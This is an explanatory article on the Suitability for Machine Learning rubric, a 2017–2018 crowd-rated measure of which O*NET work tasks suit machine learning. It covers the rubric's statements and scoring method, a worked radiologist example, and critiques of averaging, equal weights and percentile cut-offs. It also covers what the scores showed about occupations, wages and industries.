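# The Suitability for Machine Learning rubric: scoring which work tasks machines can learn

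## What is the SML rubric, and what was it meant to find out?

The Suitability for Machine Learning (SML) rubric is a list of statements about a piece of work. People rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Stronger agreement means the work is better suited to machine learning (ML), the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve at a task through experience. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) reprints one of the statements, which says that the task doesn't require a detailed, wide-ranging conversation with a customer or anyone else.

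Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first version of the rubric in December 2017. It had 21 items and accompanied their *Science* article, *What can machine learning do?* In May 2018, with Daniel Rock, then also at MIT, they extended it to 23 items in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* and applied it across the US economy.

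According to the *Science* article, many people expected ML to change work, but they did not agree on which tasks ML systems did well, and so agreed little about which workers would be affected. The rubric was meant to settle the first question by scoring individual tasks, whose scores could then be added up to answer the second. Both publications predate the wide use of large language models (LLMs), the AI models trained on large amounts of text that can write, converse, reason and use software. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) still includes the scores among its measures of how AI affects occupations.

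### Occupations as bundles of tasks

The rubric scores individual tasks because its authors, like many labour economists, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. They took the idea from David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace workers in mental and manual tasks that follow explicit rules, and complement them in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. Most jobs contain both kinds of task, so a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest, and a forecast for the whole job has to start from its tasks.

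Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock took the parts of each occupation from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET has a list of tasks written specifically for each occupation. Most tasks link to one or more detailed work activities (DWAs), which are more general descriptions that several occupations share. For example, one task for the occupation "Online merchants" is to deliver e-mail confirmation of completed transactions and shipment, which links to the DWA "Execute sales or other financial transactions". Gambling cage workers, who cash checks and process credit card advances for casino patrons, have the same DWA.

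The 2018 paper covered 964 occupations, 18,156 tasks and 2,069 DWAs. Raters scored the DWAs rather than the tasks, which cut the number of items to about a ninth but made the scores less precise. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, including Rock, used the merchants and the cage workers to illustrate this problem in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study of LLMs and work. One would expect the cage worker to carry out the transaction in person and the merchant to do it entirely at a computer, but the DWA has the same score for both. Some tasks have no DWA at all, such as a kindergarten teacher's task of involving parent volunteers in children's activities. O*NET's structure has changed little since. Release 31.0 holds 1,016 occupations, 18,838 task statements and 2,087 DWAs, with 24,087 links between tasks and DWAs.

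Eloundou and colleagues raised a deeper worry about the task view underlying their own work. A list of tasks may leave out skills that a job requires but nobody writes down, and some tasks depend on earlier ones. If such lists misrepresent how people work, scores based on them are misleading too. Researchers have mostly accepted this risk because they lack a better unit. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used the same database to sort 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot by the work involved, but with 332 "intermediate" activities, which are broader groups of DWAs.

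### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

The authors expected ML to reach different tasks from earlier software. Their reasoning drew on Polanyi's paradox, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Almost nobody can explain how they recognise a face, ride a bike or understand speech, even though almost anyone can do these things. Programmers had to write down every step the computer was to take, so they couldn't automate a task if nobody could state its steps.

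Automation by hand-written software was therefore limited to routine, highly structured work. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell considered this a key reason demand had fallen for clerks and factory workers, who earn mid-range pay, but had held up for lower-paid janitors and home health aides and for higher-paid physicians.

Supervised learning, the dominant ML method when they wrote, gets around the paradox by training a program on inputs paired with correct outputs. The developer specifies the task, a measure of performance and the examples to learn from. An algorithm then finds a function that turns the inputs into the outputs, so no person has to state the rule. In skin cancer detection, for instance, the inputs are images of lesions and the outputs are diagnoses. Byron Spice of Carnegie Mellon reported in *Machine Learning Will Change Jobs* (2017) that more than 130,000 labelled examples were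 available for this task.

The source of the correct outputs affects how well a program can perform. A program that learns from doctors' judgements may be no more skilled than the doctors, although it can pool the experience of many of them. One that learns from the results of later biopsies learns from the true answer, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell noted that such programs could diagnose more accurately than human doctors.

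With this method, whether a worker can explain the steps matters much less than whether someone can collect enough examples with the right answers attached, or at least recognise a good answer automatically. Machines can therefore learn some work that had seemed to require a person. Transcripts of online sales chats can train a simple chatbot to pick the replies most likely to lead to a sale. Design software can search through possible shapes for a heat exchanger and test each one in simulation against the required weight, strength and cooling rate. Neither task is routine in the older sense, so the two authors thought that extrapolating from the last wave of automation would be misleading.

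### The eight criteria

The *Science* article condenses the rubric into eight criteria for a suitable task. They describe ML as it stood in 2017.

1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs. A program can learn to label a photograph with a breed of dog, or to estimate from a loan application how likely the borrower is to default. What it learns is a statistical correlation, which may not capture cause and effect.

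2. Large digital data sets of such input-output pairs exist, or someone can create them. More examples make for more accurate learning, and in many domains deep neural networks, the layered models behind most of the recent progress, showed no sign of levelling off as the examples increased. The data must include every relevant input, since a program cannot find a pattern in variables that it never receives. It will also reproduce any bias in the examples. A firm that lacks data can record its customer interactions, pay people to label cases, or simulate the problem.

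3. The task gives clear feedback, with definable goals and metrics. People need to be able to say what a good result is, even if they cannot say how to reach it. The measure should also fit the whole system: a city wants traffic to flow everywhere, and the best setting for one intersection may not serve that end.

4. The task needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge or common sense. ML was strong at finding associations in data and weak at complex planning. It did well at video games that reward quick reactions, and less well at games where the best move depends on remembering something that happened long before. Chess and Go were exceptions, because a computer can simulate them perfectly and so generate millions of labelled examples for itself.

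5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision. A large neural network's output depended on up to hundreds of millions of numerical weights, and its intermediate steps often matched no concept that a person would use. Programs could diagnose some cancers or pneumonia as well as expert doctors but were poor at explaining why.

6. The task tolerates error. Because ML systems reach their answers statistically, developers can rarely train them to 100% accuracy.

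7. The thing to be learned does not change quickly. Training works when future cases resemble past ones; otherwise the developer must retrain the system, and success depends on whether new data arrive faster than the world changes. Spam filters manage this because new e-mail comes in faster than spammers alter their methods.

8. The task requires no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility. This one concerns robots more than learning: machines were still clumsy at handling objects in unstructured surroundings.

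LLMs have since weakened several of these limits, most clearly the one on reasoning. In 2017, though, the criteria could separate tasks within a single job, such as a lawyer's. Using their rubric, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell found that an ML system could learn to help sort the documents that might matter in a lawsuit, but would be much less able to interview witnesses or work out how to win.

A single score for lawyers would hide differences between their tasks. O*NET lists searching and examining legal records among them, as well as interviewing clients and witnesses to gather evidence. In document review, a model takes in a text and produces a label, past cases can supply examples, and a lawyer can catch some of the mistakes. In an interview, the next question depends on what the witness has just said and on a lot of knowledge about people, and there is no obvious data set of correct next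 questions.

### Exposure and job loss

SML measures exposure, the term economists use for how much a technology could change the way people do a task or an occupation. Exposure includes both automation, in which a machine does the task in a person's place, and augmentation, in which it helps the person do it, so a task can be suitable for ML without anyone losing a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues read a high score as a sign of where ML might transform a job most, which leaves open whether the worker gains or loses. Mitchell told Spice he guessed that dermatologists would become better at their work and have more time for patients.

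The *Science* article sets out six economic factors that shape how exposure affects jobs and wages. The most familiar is substitution, in which a machine replaces a person in a task and the same output then requires less labour. But output rarely stays the same, because automation can also lower prices, which leads people to buy more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy for each 1% change in price.

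Suppose clients buy 1,000 document reviews a year at $100 each, and each review takes a lawyer one hour. Total spending is $100,000. Software then cuts the time per review by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%, to $90. If the price elasticity of demand is −2, clients buy 20% more reviews. Spending rises to $108,000 (1,200 × $90), and lawyers' hours rise from 1,000 to 1,080. If the elasticity is −0.5, clients buy only 5% more reviews. Spending falls to $94,500 (1,050 × $90), and hours fall to 945. The software and the task's exposure are the same in both cases. A price cut raises total spending when the elasticity is more negative than −1. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell pointed to air travel, where spending and employment both grew as technology lowered the price. But if the software did the whole review, extra sales would give the lawyers no extra hours.

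The third factor is complementarity. When one task becomes cheap, demand rises for other tasks that go with it, as demand for human programmers rose once machines took over calculation. The fourth factor is income, since automation can change how much people earn and therefore what they buy. As Americans have become richer, they have spent more on restaurant meals, which creates work for cooks and waiters. The fifth factor is the elasticity of labour supply, meaning how readily people move into or out of a kind of work as its pay changes. Many people can already drive, so higher demand for ride-hailing drivers brings in more drivers and barely changes their pay. Data science takes longer to learn, so changes in demand for data scientists mainly affect their wages.

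The last factor is the redesign of business processes, which became the main theme of the 2018 paper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered an extreme case in which a firm needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one limits output. If a contract requires workers to spend part of each day on tasks that a machine could do for almost nothing, they have less time for the tasks that only people can do. The firm gains by splitting up the job and combining the human parts into new jobs. Such changes are slow when they require many other changes. Driverless trucks in cities might require new traffic laws, liability rules and insurance, whereas a call centre could switch to a virtual assistant with relatively little redesign.

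### The limits the authors set

The 2018 paper states that the rubric measures technical feasibility. The rubric leaves out the economic, organisational, legal, cultural and social influences on whether anyone adopts ML for a task, so most of the six factors lie outside the score. But two of the eight criteria, how much error a task can tolerate and whether somebody is owed an explanation, depend on law and custom as well as on software.

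Brynjolfsson and colleagues also limited themselves to ML as it then existed and to fairly near-term uses. They thought it daunting to imagine every way entrepreneurs might automate a task, and judged what current ML could do to be a much narrower and more definable question. This limit made the exercise possible but tied the answers to a date. They noted, for example, that they had counted extensive physical activity as an obstacle, and wrote that the rubric would need updating as the technology moved. By 2023 Rock had joined Eloundou and colleagues in writing a separate rubric for LLMs, under which a task counts as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality.

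## How does the rubric turn a work activity into a score?

Machine-learning experts helped Brynjolfsson and his co-authors choose the rubric's statements. Online workers then rated how true each statement was of each work activity. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score for the activity, then averaged again to score tasks and occupations.

### What the statements cover

*The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, which proposes a rival measure based on patents, lists 21 of the rubric's statements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used 23 in 2018, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's later web page, *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*, also gives 23. The 2018 paper leaves the wording to an online supplement, and neither its text nor the list of 21 identifies the other two. The 2017 version had 21 statements, so the list may come from that version.

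The list has no headings, but its statements fall roughly into five groups:

- Data and format (eight statements). People can specify the inputs and outputs in "machine-readable format", and a computer can record the information. The work mainly consists of matching information to concepts, labels, predictions or actions, and someone could recast it as multiple-choice questions, rankings, numerical predictions or groupings. Four more statements say that the task involves text, images or video, speech, or some other type of data.
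- Feedback and error (two). The worker learns immediately whether the output was a success, and the output is "error tolerant".
- Reasoning and planning (four). The task needs no "complex, abstract reasoning", no long-term planning and no wide range of complex outputs, and many of its components take "a second or less". The time limit echoes the AI researcher Andrew Ng's "one-second rule", which Brynjolfsson and Mitchell cite for ML's strength at quick reactions.
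- Human contact (three). It doesn't matter whether the output seems to come from a person, nobody needs an explanation of decisions during the work, and the task involves no "detailed, wide-ranging conversational interaction".
- Routine and repetition (four). The task is highly routine and frequent, it is "describable with rules", each instance resembles the others, and the actions follow a very specific order.

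The statements on routine fit poorly with the rubric's rationale, which was that ML would matter because it could learn tasks whose rules nobody can state. These statements give a task more points if somebody can state its rules. Repetition does help ML by producing examples to learn from. But ordinary software could already do much of the work that rules describe, so the statements partly measure suitability for that older kind of automation.

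Other criteria from the *Science* article are hard to find on the list. None of the 21 statements is about dexterity alone, and none is about how quickly the thing to be learned changes, though the two missing statements may cover one or both. Some statements are also awkward to rate. One combines two claims, that actions must follow a specific order and that the task is easy to practise, so a rater who agrees with only one of them has no good answer.

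### From ratings to scores

The researchers based their criteria on interviews with leading ML experts. Experts then validated the rubric, and a team at MIT tried it on a representative set of tasks. For the full set of activities, workers on CrowdFlower, an online platform that paid people to do small jobs, rated each statement on the five-point scale, with 3 as the neutral answer.

Ten people scored each activity, according to Brynjolfsson's (2020) workshop slides, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. The slides and the authors' 2019 work both count 2,059 activities, while the 2018 paper counts 2,069, so the figure of ten may belong to a later round of rating. An online catalogue still under review gives about seven responses per activity for the 2018 data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and mentions a filter for responses that give the same answer throughout (zero variance). Ten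 raters scoring 2,059 activities on 23 statements would have had to give 473,570 ratings.

The 2018 paper describes its scores as averages of median ratings. This probably means taking the median of the raters' answers to each statement, then averaging those medians across the statements. Suppose ten people rate whether a task is highly routine, and answer 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The mean is 4.3 but the median is 5, so one careless or confused rater has little effect on the median.

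A task takes the score of the activity that O*NET links to it, or an average if there are several. The authors then weight each task by O*NET's rating of its importance to the occupation:

occupation score = sum of (task importance × task score) ÷ sum of task importance

The weights probably matter little, judging by later measures of exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory built one from people's queries to the AI model Claude and weighted tasks by the time workers spend on them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that they found this weighting made little difference to their occupation scores. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results), reports a correlation of 0.9995 between importance-weighted and unweighted scores. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses AI models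 as raters, every weighting gives scores that correlate at 0.995 or more. Importance ratings run only from 1 to 5, and an occupation has about 20 tasks, so no single task affects the score much.

By 2019 the authors had collected new ratings through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for small online jobs, with some refinements and better quality control. They also began counting only the highest of the four data-type ratings, because a task can suit ML without using every type. Reading X-rays, for instance, depends on images and should not lose points because it involves no speech.

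The rule can change a score considerably. For example, an activity might have a rating of 5 for images, 1 for each of the other three data types, and 4 for each of the other 17 statements. The average of all 21 ratings is 3.62. If the image rating is the only data type rating counted, the average of the remaining 18 ratings is 4.06.

The highest task score fell from 4.48 to 4.0 between the two versions, and the lowest fell from 2.38 to 2.13. Several things differed, including the raters, so these figures alone cannot show which version was more accurate.

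### A worked example

O*NET lists 27 tasks for radiologists, one of which is to interpret images using computer-aided detection or diagnosis systems. Suppose this task links to a single activity, analyzing medical images. The table gives invented median ratings for that activity, using the 21 printed statements and the 2019 rule on data types. The ratings for the data types are 5 for images, 4 for text, 2 for speech and 3 for other data, so only the 5 for images counts.

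| Group | Invented median ratings | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Data and format | Machine-readable 5; recordable 5; matching information 5; multiple-choice form 5; highest data type 5 | 25 |
| Feedback and error | Immediate feedback 2; error tolerant 2 | 4 |
| Reasoning and planning | No wide range of complex outputs 4; no abstract reasoning 3; no long-term planning 5; quick components 3 | 15 |
| Human contact | Need not seem human 3; no wide-ranging conversation 4; no explanations 2 | 9 |
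| Routine and repetition | Routine and frequent 5; describable with rules 3; similar instances 4; specific order 3 | 15 |
| Total (18 entries) | | 68 |

The activity's score is 68 ÷ 18, or 3.78, and the task inherits it. To keep the next step short, suppose that radiologists had only two other tasks: developing treatment plans, with a score of 3.20, and administering sedation, with a score of 2.90. If the importance ratings are 5 for interpreting images, 4 for treatment plans and 3 for sedation, the occupation's score is:

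(5 × 3.78 + 4 × 3.20 + 3 × 2.90) ÷ 12 = 3.37

Without the weights it would be 3.29.

### What an average can hide

Now suppose a privacy law forbids hospitals from recording either the images or the diagnoses. The rating for recordable information drops from 5 to 1. A developer has no examples to train a program on, so the activity is unsuitable for supervised learning. Yet its score falls only to 64 ÷ 18, or 3.56, which is still above the 2018 average of 3.47 for all activities.

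A rater might well mark down related statements too. If the rating for machine-readable inputs and outputs also fell to 1, the score would be 3.33, still on the suitable side of neutral. The effect on the occupation's score is smaller. In the three-task example, the first change alone lowers the radiologists' score from 3.37 to 3.27. If the occupation had 27 equally important tasks, the same change would lower its score by less than 0.01.

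The main problem with the design is that averaging lets good ratings offset a failure on any condition, even an indispensable one. With 23 equally weighted statements, changing one rating from 5 to 1 lowers the score by only 0.17. An activity rated 1 on one statement and 5 on the other 22 would score 4.83, higher than any activity scored in 2018.

The companion paper *Machine Learning and Occupational Change* gave a partial answer by also trying Boolean combinations of the ratings, which join conditions with "and" and "or". It became the third essay in Rock's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Essays on information technology, intangible capital, and the economics of artificial intelligence*. The main scores in the 2018 paper remained averages.

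Suppose, as an invented example of such a combination, that an activity counts as suitable only if it rates at least 4 on machine-readable inputs and outputs, on recordable information, and on at least one data type. Analyzing medical images would pass with its original ratings but fail under the privacy law, however routine the work is. Taking the lowest rating among the indispensable conditions would work like an "and", whereas the 2019 rule on data types already works like an "or" because one high rating is enough.

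But someone must still decide which conditions are indispensable, and that depends on how people will use the program. If the invented rule also required a rating of 4 for error tolerance, image analysis would fail even without the privacy law. That makes sense if the program works alone, but much less if a radiologist checks its results. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell described a "learning apprentice", a program that assists a worker and learns from the worker's decisions. A strict rule could exclude tasks in which ML would be useful as an assistant. It would also make small differences between ratings matter more, because a median of 3 would fail where a median of 4 would pass.

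### Equal weights and the concierge problem

When every statement has the same weight, a subject counts for more if more statements cover it. The printed list has four statements on routine and only one on conversation with other people. Septiandri and colleagues thought this imbalance helped to explain why concierges received high SML scores and managers much lower ones, although both jobs depend on dealing with people. They also suspected that the raters had not fully understood such work.

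Concierges' high score seems to come more from the rubric's equal weights than from rater error. They scored 3.90 in 2018, against an average of 3.47 for all occupations. If the raters had wrongly given every concierge task a 5 instead of a 1 on the statement about conversation, correcting the error would lower the occupation's score only to 3.73, because that statement is one of 23 with equal weight. Two other statements also bear on human contact, one about explanations and one about whether an output seems to come from a person. Changing all three from 5 to 1 on every task would lower the score to 3.38. The raters would have had to be very wrong to justify that change, so better rating alone probably wouldn't have moved concierges to the lower half.

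Unequal weights would have needed some justification. In 2018 the economic effects of ML were still small, and the authors had little evidence for estimating how much each condition mattered. Equal weights at least let a reader see how each rating contributes to the score and recalculate it with different weights.

### Whether laypeople can judge the tasks

Septiandri and colleagues object to crowd rating more generally, because raters with different expertise or cultural backgrounds may judge the same task inconsistently. The design reduces this risk because the experts used their knowledge of ML to choose the statements, and most of the statements describe the task rather than the technology. A layperson can usually tell whether a job involves long conversations or long-term planning.

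This defence is weaker for statements that take some technical knowledge to judge, such as whether somebody could express a task's inputs in machine-readable form or turn the task into a prediction problem. Raters may also know little about the job, and the short description of an activity gives them few details. ML experts would have the same difficulty with unfamiliar occupations.

Adding raters reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If ten people make independent errors of about one point each, the error in their average is about a third of a point, and averaging across statements can reduce it further. But if most people underestimate how much conversation a concierge's job requires, asking more of them will not correct the score. Even small shared errors could change the ranking of occupations, because their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.11 in 2018.

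Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) instead surveyed more than 150 academics and industry experts in ML, robotics and AI, who gave over 4,500 ratings of how automatable particular tasks were. They then trained a statistical model to link the ratings to the skills, knowledge and abilities that the tasks require, and used it to estimate scores for more than 2,000 activities. Spread evenly, the ratings would come to only about two per activity, so they relied on the model to extend the experts' judgements to most of the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used crowd rating, which let them collect direct judgements on every activity.

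The 2018 paper does not report how closely the crowd raters agreed with each other or with the MIT team. Those figures would help to show how well the crowd did. Septiandri and colleagues did measure agreement for part of their own method. Two of them independently judged whether 100 patents were relevant to the tasks matched with them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

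In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, each AI model's occupation scores have a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the combined score of three models. Some of that agreement is automatic if the combined score includes the model's own ratings. High agreement also would not prove that the ratings are accurate, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

Septiandri and colleagues consider patents a more objective basis than crowd opinion. Their program matches the text of each task to the most similar AI patent, so the measure is easy to repeat as new patents appear. But textual similarity can also mislead. For example, the program matched a patent for planning radiotherapy with the task of developing treatment plans for people with substance abuse problems. Crowd workers might misjudge that task in other ways, but they would be unlikely to make this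 mistake.

### Why new ratings would not update the scores

Septiandri and colleagues also criticise SML for relying on one-time labelling. They argue that a copywriter's exposure, for example, should rise as language models improve, but a fixed score stays the same. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* avoids this by scoring tasks at four stages of AI progress.

Repeating the original survey would not solve the problem, because its statements mostly describe the work, not what machines can do. Writing an advertising campaign takes about as much abstract reasoning now as it did in 2018, so a careful rater would still disagree that the task needs none. The rubric assumes that such reasoning makes a task unsuitable, so the activity would still lose points even though LLMs can now do much of that reasoning.

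An update would have to remove or rewrite the statements that no longer describe a limit of the technology. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab planned similar rubrics for other technologies, such as robotics. For LLMs, Eloundou and colleagues dropped the list of conditions and had raters judge directly how much time they could save.

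## What did the scores show about occupations?

In 2018 the average occupation scored 3.47, a little above the neutral 3, and most occupations scored nearly the same. Tasks differed much more, as the figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported show:

| | Occupations | Tasks | Activities (DWAs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean SML | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Lowest | 2.78 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
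| 25th percentile | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 75th percentile | 3.50 | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Highest | 3.90 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| Count | 966 | 19,612 | 2,069 |

The counts differ from those in the paper's text, which gives 964 occupations and 18,156 tasks, and the paper doesn't explain why. The extra 1,456 tasks are only about 7% of the larger total, so they probably have little effect on the averages.

These were the occupations at the two ends of the ranking:

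| Highest | SML | Lowest | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concierges | 3.90 | Massage therapists | 2.78 |
| Mechanical drafters | 3.90 | Animal scientists | 3.09 |
| Morticians, undertakers and funeral directors | 3.89 | Archeologists | 3.11 |
| Credit authorizers | 3.78 | Public address system and other announcers | 3.13 |
| Brokerage clerks | 3.78 | Plasterers and stucco masons | 3.14 |

Some of these rankings are easy to understand. Credit authorizers and brokerage clerks work with digital records, while massage therapists and plasterers work with their hands, which the authors counted as an obstacle. The high rank of funeral directors is more surprising, because they spend much of their time with bereaved families, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had judged comforting patients to be much less suitable for ML than reading medical images. Economists, the profession of two of the three authors,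 scored 3.46, almost exactly the average.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* recalculated the scores for the 659 occupations that had importance weights and also found a narrow range, from 2.83 to 3.91.

### Why occupations scored so alike

An occupation's score is an average of its tasks' scores, so high and low scores partly cancel out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues described this as diversification, because a worker with many different tasks is less exposed to a change in any one of them, much as an investor with shares in many companies is less exposed to any one company.

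Brynjolfsson told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2019) that a typical occupation has 20 to 30 tasks. If each occupation were a random draw of 20 unrelated tasks, the standard deviation of occupation scores would be 0.31 ÷ √20, or about 0.07. The observed figure is 0.11. By this rough calculation, chance alone would account for about 40% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) between occupations. With 30 tasks, it would account for about a quarter.

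Occupations differ only slightly in their suitability for ML. Half of them score between 3.40 and 3.50. An occupation would move from one end of that range to the other if raters changed their answer to just one of the 23 statements by 2.3 points on each task, so the order of two occupations near the middle is not a reliable sign of which is more suitable.

The positions at the ends of the ranking are more reliable than those in the middle. Massage therapists scored 0.69 below the mean, ten times the spread expected if tasks were grouped into occupations at random, so chance grouping cannot explain their low score. Errors shared by the raters could still explain part of it.

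### From mixed scores to redesigned jobs

The paper's main conclusion came from how much task scores varied within an occupation, measured by their standard deviation, sdSML. In the paper, a high sdSML indicates potential for reorganisation. For example, a job with four tasks that all score 3.5 and a job with two tasks at 3.0 and two at 4.0 both average 3.5, but sdSML is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A firm could give the second job's two high-scoring tasks to a machine and build a new job around the rest, but the first job has no obvious place to divide it.

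The argument for redesigning jobs is strongest when a firm needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, which economists call Leontief production. Suppose a legal case takes one hour of document review and one hour of interviews, and ten lawyers each work eight hours a day. They finish 40 cases a day. If software takes over the review at almost no cost, the lawyers can finish 80 cases by spending the whole day on interviews. But if their contracts still commit them to four hours of review a day, they still finish 40, and the firm gains nothing from the software.

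Brynjolfsson and colleagues, following a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, argued that redesigning jobs also moves risk from the firm to its workers. ML needs measurable outputs, so it tends to take over the tasks in which a worker's performance is easiest to judge, leaving people with tasks that are harder to judge. A sales agent whose bonus depends on the number of routine orders knows fairly well how much a good month will pay. If software takes the orders and the agent handles only difficult complaints, the bonus has to depend on a noisier measure, such as whether customers stay, and the firm may have to pay more to make up for the uncertainty.

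sdSML is a crude guide to any of this. It measures how much the scores differ, not whether anyone can separate the tasks. A lawyer may learn from reading the documents what to ask the witness, and would interview less well after handing over the reading. It also ignores the level of the scores: tasks at 2.5 and 3.5 give the same sdSML as tasks at 3.5 and 4.5, although ML might be of little use for either of the tasks in the lower pair.

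The number the authors gave as evidence, a within-occupation standard deviation of task scores of 0.596 (17.2% of the mean), is also a problem. It is almost twice the standard deviation of all tasks together. This can't be right if both figures describe the same scores, because the variance of all tasks is the sum of the variance between occupations and the average variance within them. With standard deviations of 0.31 overall and 0.11 between occupations, the typical figure within an occupation should be close to √(0.31² − 0.11²), or 0.29.

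A 2018 research brief by Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeats the 0.596 figure, but neither the brief nor the main text of the paper explains where it comes from. It may come from less processed ratings, before medians and averages smoothed out disagreements between raters, but that is a guess. The correction halves the variation within jobs to about 8% of the mean, but tasks within a job would still vary more than twice as much as occupations do.

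### Can few occupations be fully automated?

The paper's abstract reports that ["few occupations are fully automatable using ML"], a conclusion Rock repeated in his thesis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues based it on the share of each occupation's tasks that scored above the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of all tasks. Many occupations had several high-scoring tasks alongside low-scoring ones. With the revised scores of 2019, most occupations had some tasks above the 90th percentile, but none had all of their tasks there.

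But a percentile cutoff fixes the share of "suitable" tasks in advance, because a tenth of tasks lie above the 90th percentile no matter what machines can do. If ML improved enough to raise every task's score by a full point, the counts would not change.

The finding that most occupations have some suitable tasks and few have only suitable tasks is close to what this method would produce from random scores. If tasks were assigned to occupations at random, 20 to each, about 88% of occupations would have at least one task above the 90th percentile. The chance that all 20 tasks in an occupation scored above even the median would be about one in a million.

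A fixed score would avoid the problem, but nobody has established the score at which a machine can do a task. The choice of cut-off would greatly affect the results. Massage therapists are the only occupation with an average below the neutral 3, and no occupation reaches 4. The task scores in the table fit a bell curve well, which puts about 94% of tasks above 3. Roughly a quarter of random 20-task bundles would consist entirely of suitable tasks with a cut-off at 3, compared with practically none at 4. With the lower cut-off, the headline finding would have been that ML could fully automate a great many jobs.

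The count shows that the high-scoring tasks are scattered across the economy. If they had been concentrated in a few occupations, up to about a tenth of occupations might have had all their tasks above the 90th percentile. If ML could do only the highest-scoring tasks, it would change parts of many jobs and take over few whole ones. The percentiles do not show how far down the list ML could reach, so the researchers relied on their knowledge of the technology to judge that. Brynjolfsson told Congress, for example, that ML had made impressive advances in reading medical images but was of little use in most of a radiologist's other tasks, which was a reasonable judgement in 2019.

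Duckworth and colleagues came closer to an absolute answer by asking experts how automatable tasks were at the time. The ratings depended on the experts' opinions, but the share of automatable tasks could turn out to be large or small.

The same difficulty affects the estimate in Brynjolfsson's 2020 slides that wages for "high SML, high measurability" activities total $713 billion. He divided each occupation's wages among its tasks according to their weights, then added up the wages for tasks that were above the 90th percentile of SML and scored more than 4 for measurability. A lower percentile cutoff would have produced a larger sum without any change in what ML could do.

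A job can also disappear even if machines can't do all of its tasks. In MIT Sloan's *Machine learning will redesign, not replace, work*, an article about the 2018 results, Brynjolfsson observed that ML-based services from companies like Google could mostly replace concierges and were already doing so. A guest who finds a restaurant by phone doesn't need the concierge's other skills, even if the tasks that use them score low on suitability for machine learning.

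### Wages, cities and industries

The 2018 scores were only weakly related to pay. The correlation between an occupation's SML and its place in the wage ranking was −0.14, so lower-paid jobs scored slightly higher, but wages accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. The correlation with the wage bill (employment multiplied by wage) was 0.10. Task scores varied slightly more within better-paid jobs, as sdSML had a correlation of 0.17 with place in the wage ranking. Its correlation with the wage bill was 0.002.

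Brynjolfsson and colleagues contrasted this with the previous wave of automation, which had increased inequality by taking over routine office work. They thought it unclear whether ML would do the same, and the MIT Sloan article predicted an impact "across the wage scale about equally". The researchers also cautioned that adoption might not follow the SML ranking, because firms have most to gain from automating tasks on which they spend a lot in wages.

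The revised scores fall more steeply as wages rise. Brynjolfsson's slides report that SML drops by 0.0034 per wage percentile, under the heading that ML will affect "especially lower wage workers". That is a difference of 0.27 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles, whereas the 2018 correlation implies only about 0.04. The slides also give a t-statistic of 18.5, a measure of how clearly the slope differs from zero. If this comes from an ordinary regression on about 950 occupations, the correlation was roughly −0.5, compared with −0.14 in 2018.

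In September 2019, Brynjolfsson told Congress that the technology affected many tasks, "disproportionately those done by lower wage workers", and that the country faced growing inequality as a result. This is hard to reconcile with the message from 2018. By then, little support remained for reading the 2018 paper as evidence that ML would spare low-paid workers more than earlier automation had.

Exposure also varied by place and industry. Smaller cities had higher average scores than large ones, although the potential for ML to analyse images was concentrated in large cities. Retail, transport and warehousing, and accommodation and food services were more exposed than education and health care. The researchers calculated these results by averaging the same occupation scores according to where people work, so a city or industry with many low-paid jobs will tend to score high. They also assumed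 that a cashier or clerk does the same tasks everywhere.

It is difficult to tell how much of the change since 2018 reflects a better measure. The new rule for data types may have contributed, if many low-paid jobs use only one type. The stronger correlation with wages could also mean that the 2018 ratings were noisier, since random error weakens correlations.

The 2019 pattern did not fully hold in Canada. *Automation Affecting Canadians* (2019), from the Toronto innovation centre MaRS Discovery District, applied SML scores to Canadian jobs and found different results from the American ones for lower-wage, retail and transport workers. It had to match the two countries' occupations and assume that their tasks overlapped, so the difference may come from the matching as much as from the jobs. Measures designed for more recent AI show the reverse pattern. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates,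 and evidence* (2025) found that they rise with wages while SML scores fall, and every measure in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) also rises with wages.

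## Have the scores helped to forecast AI's effect on work?

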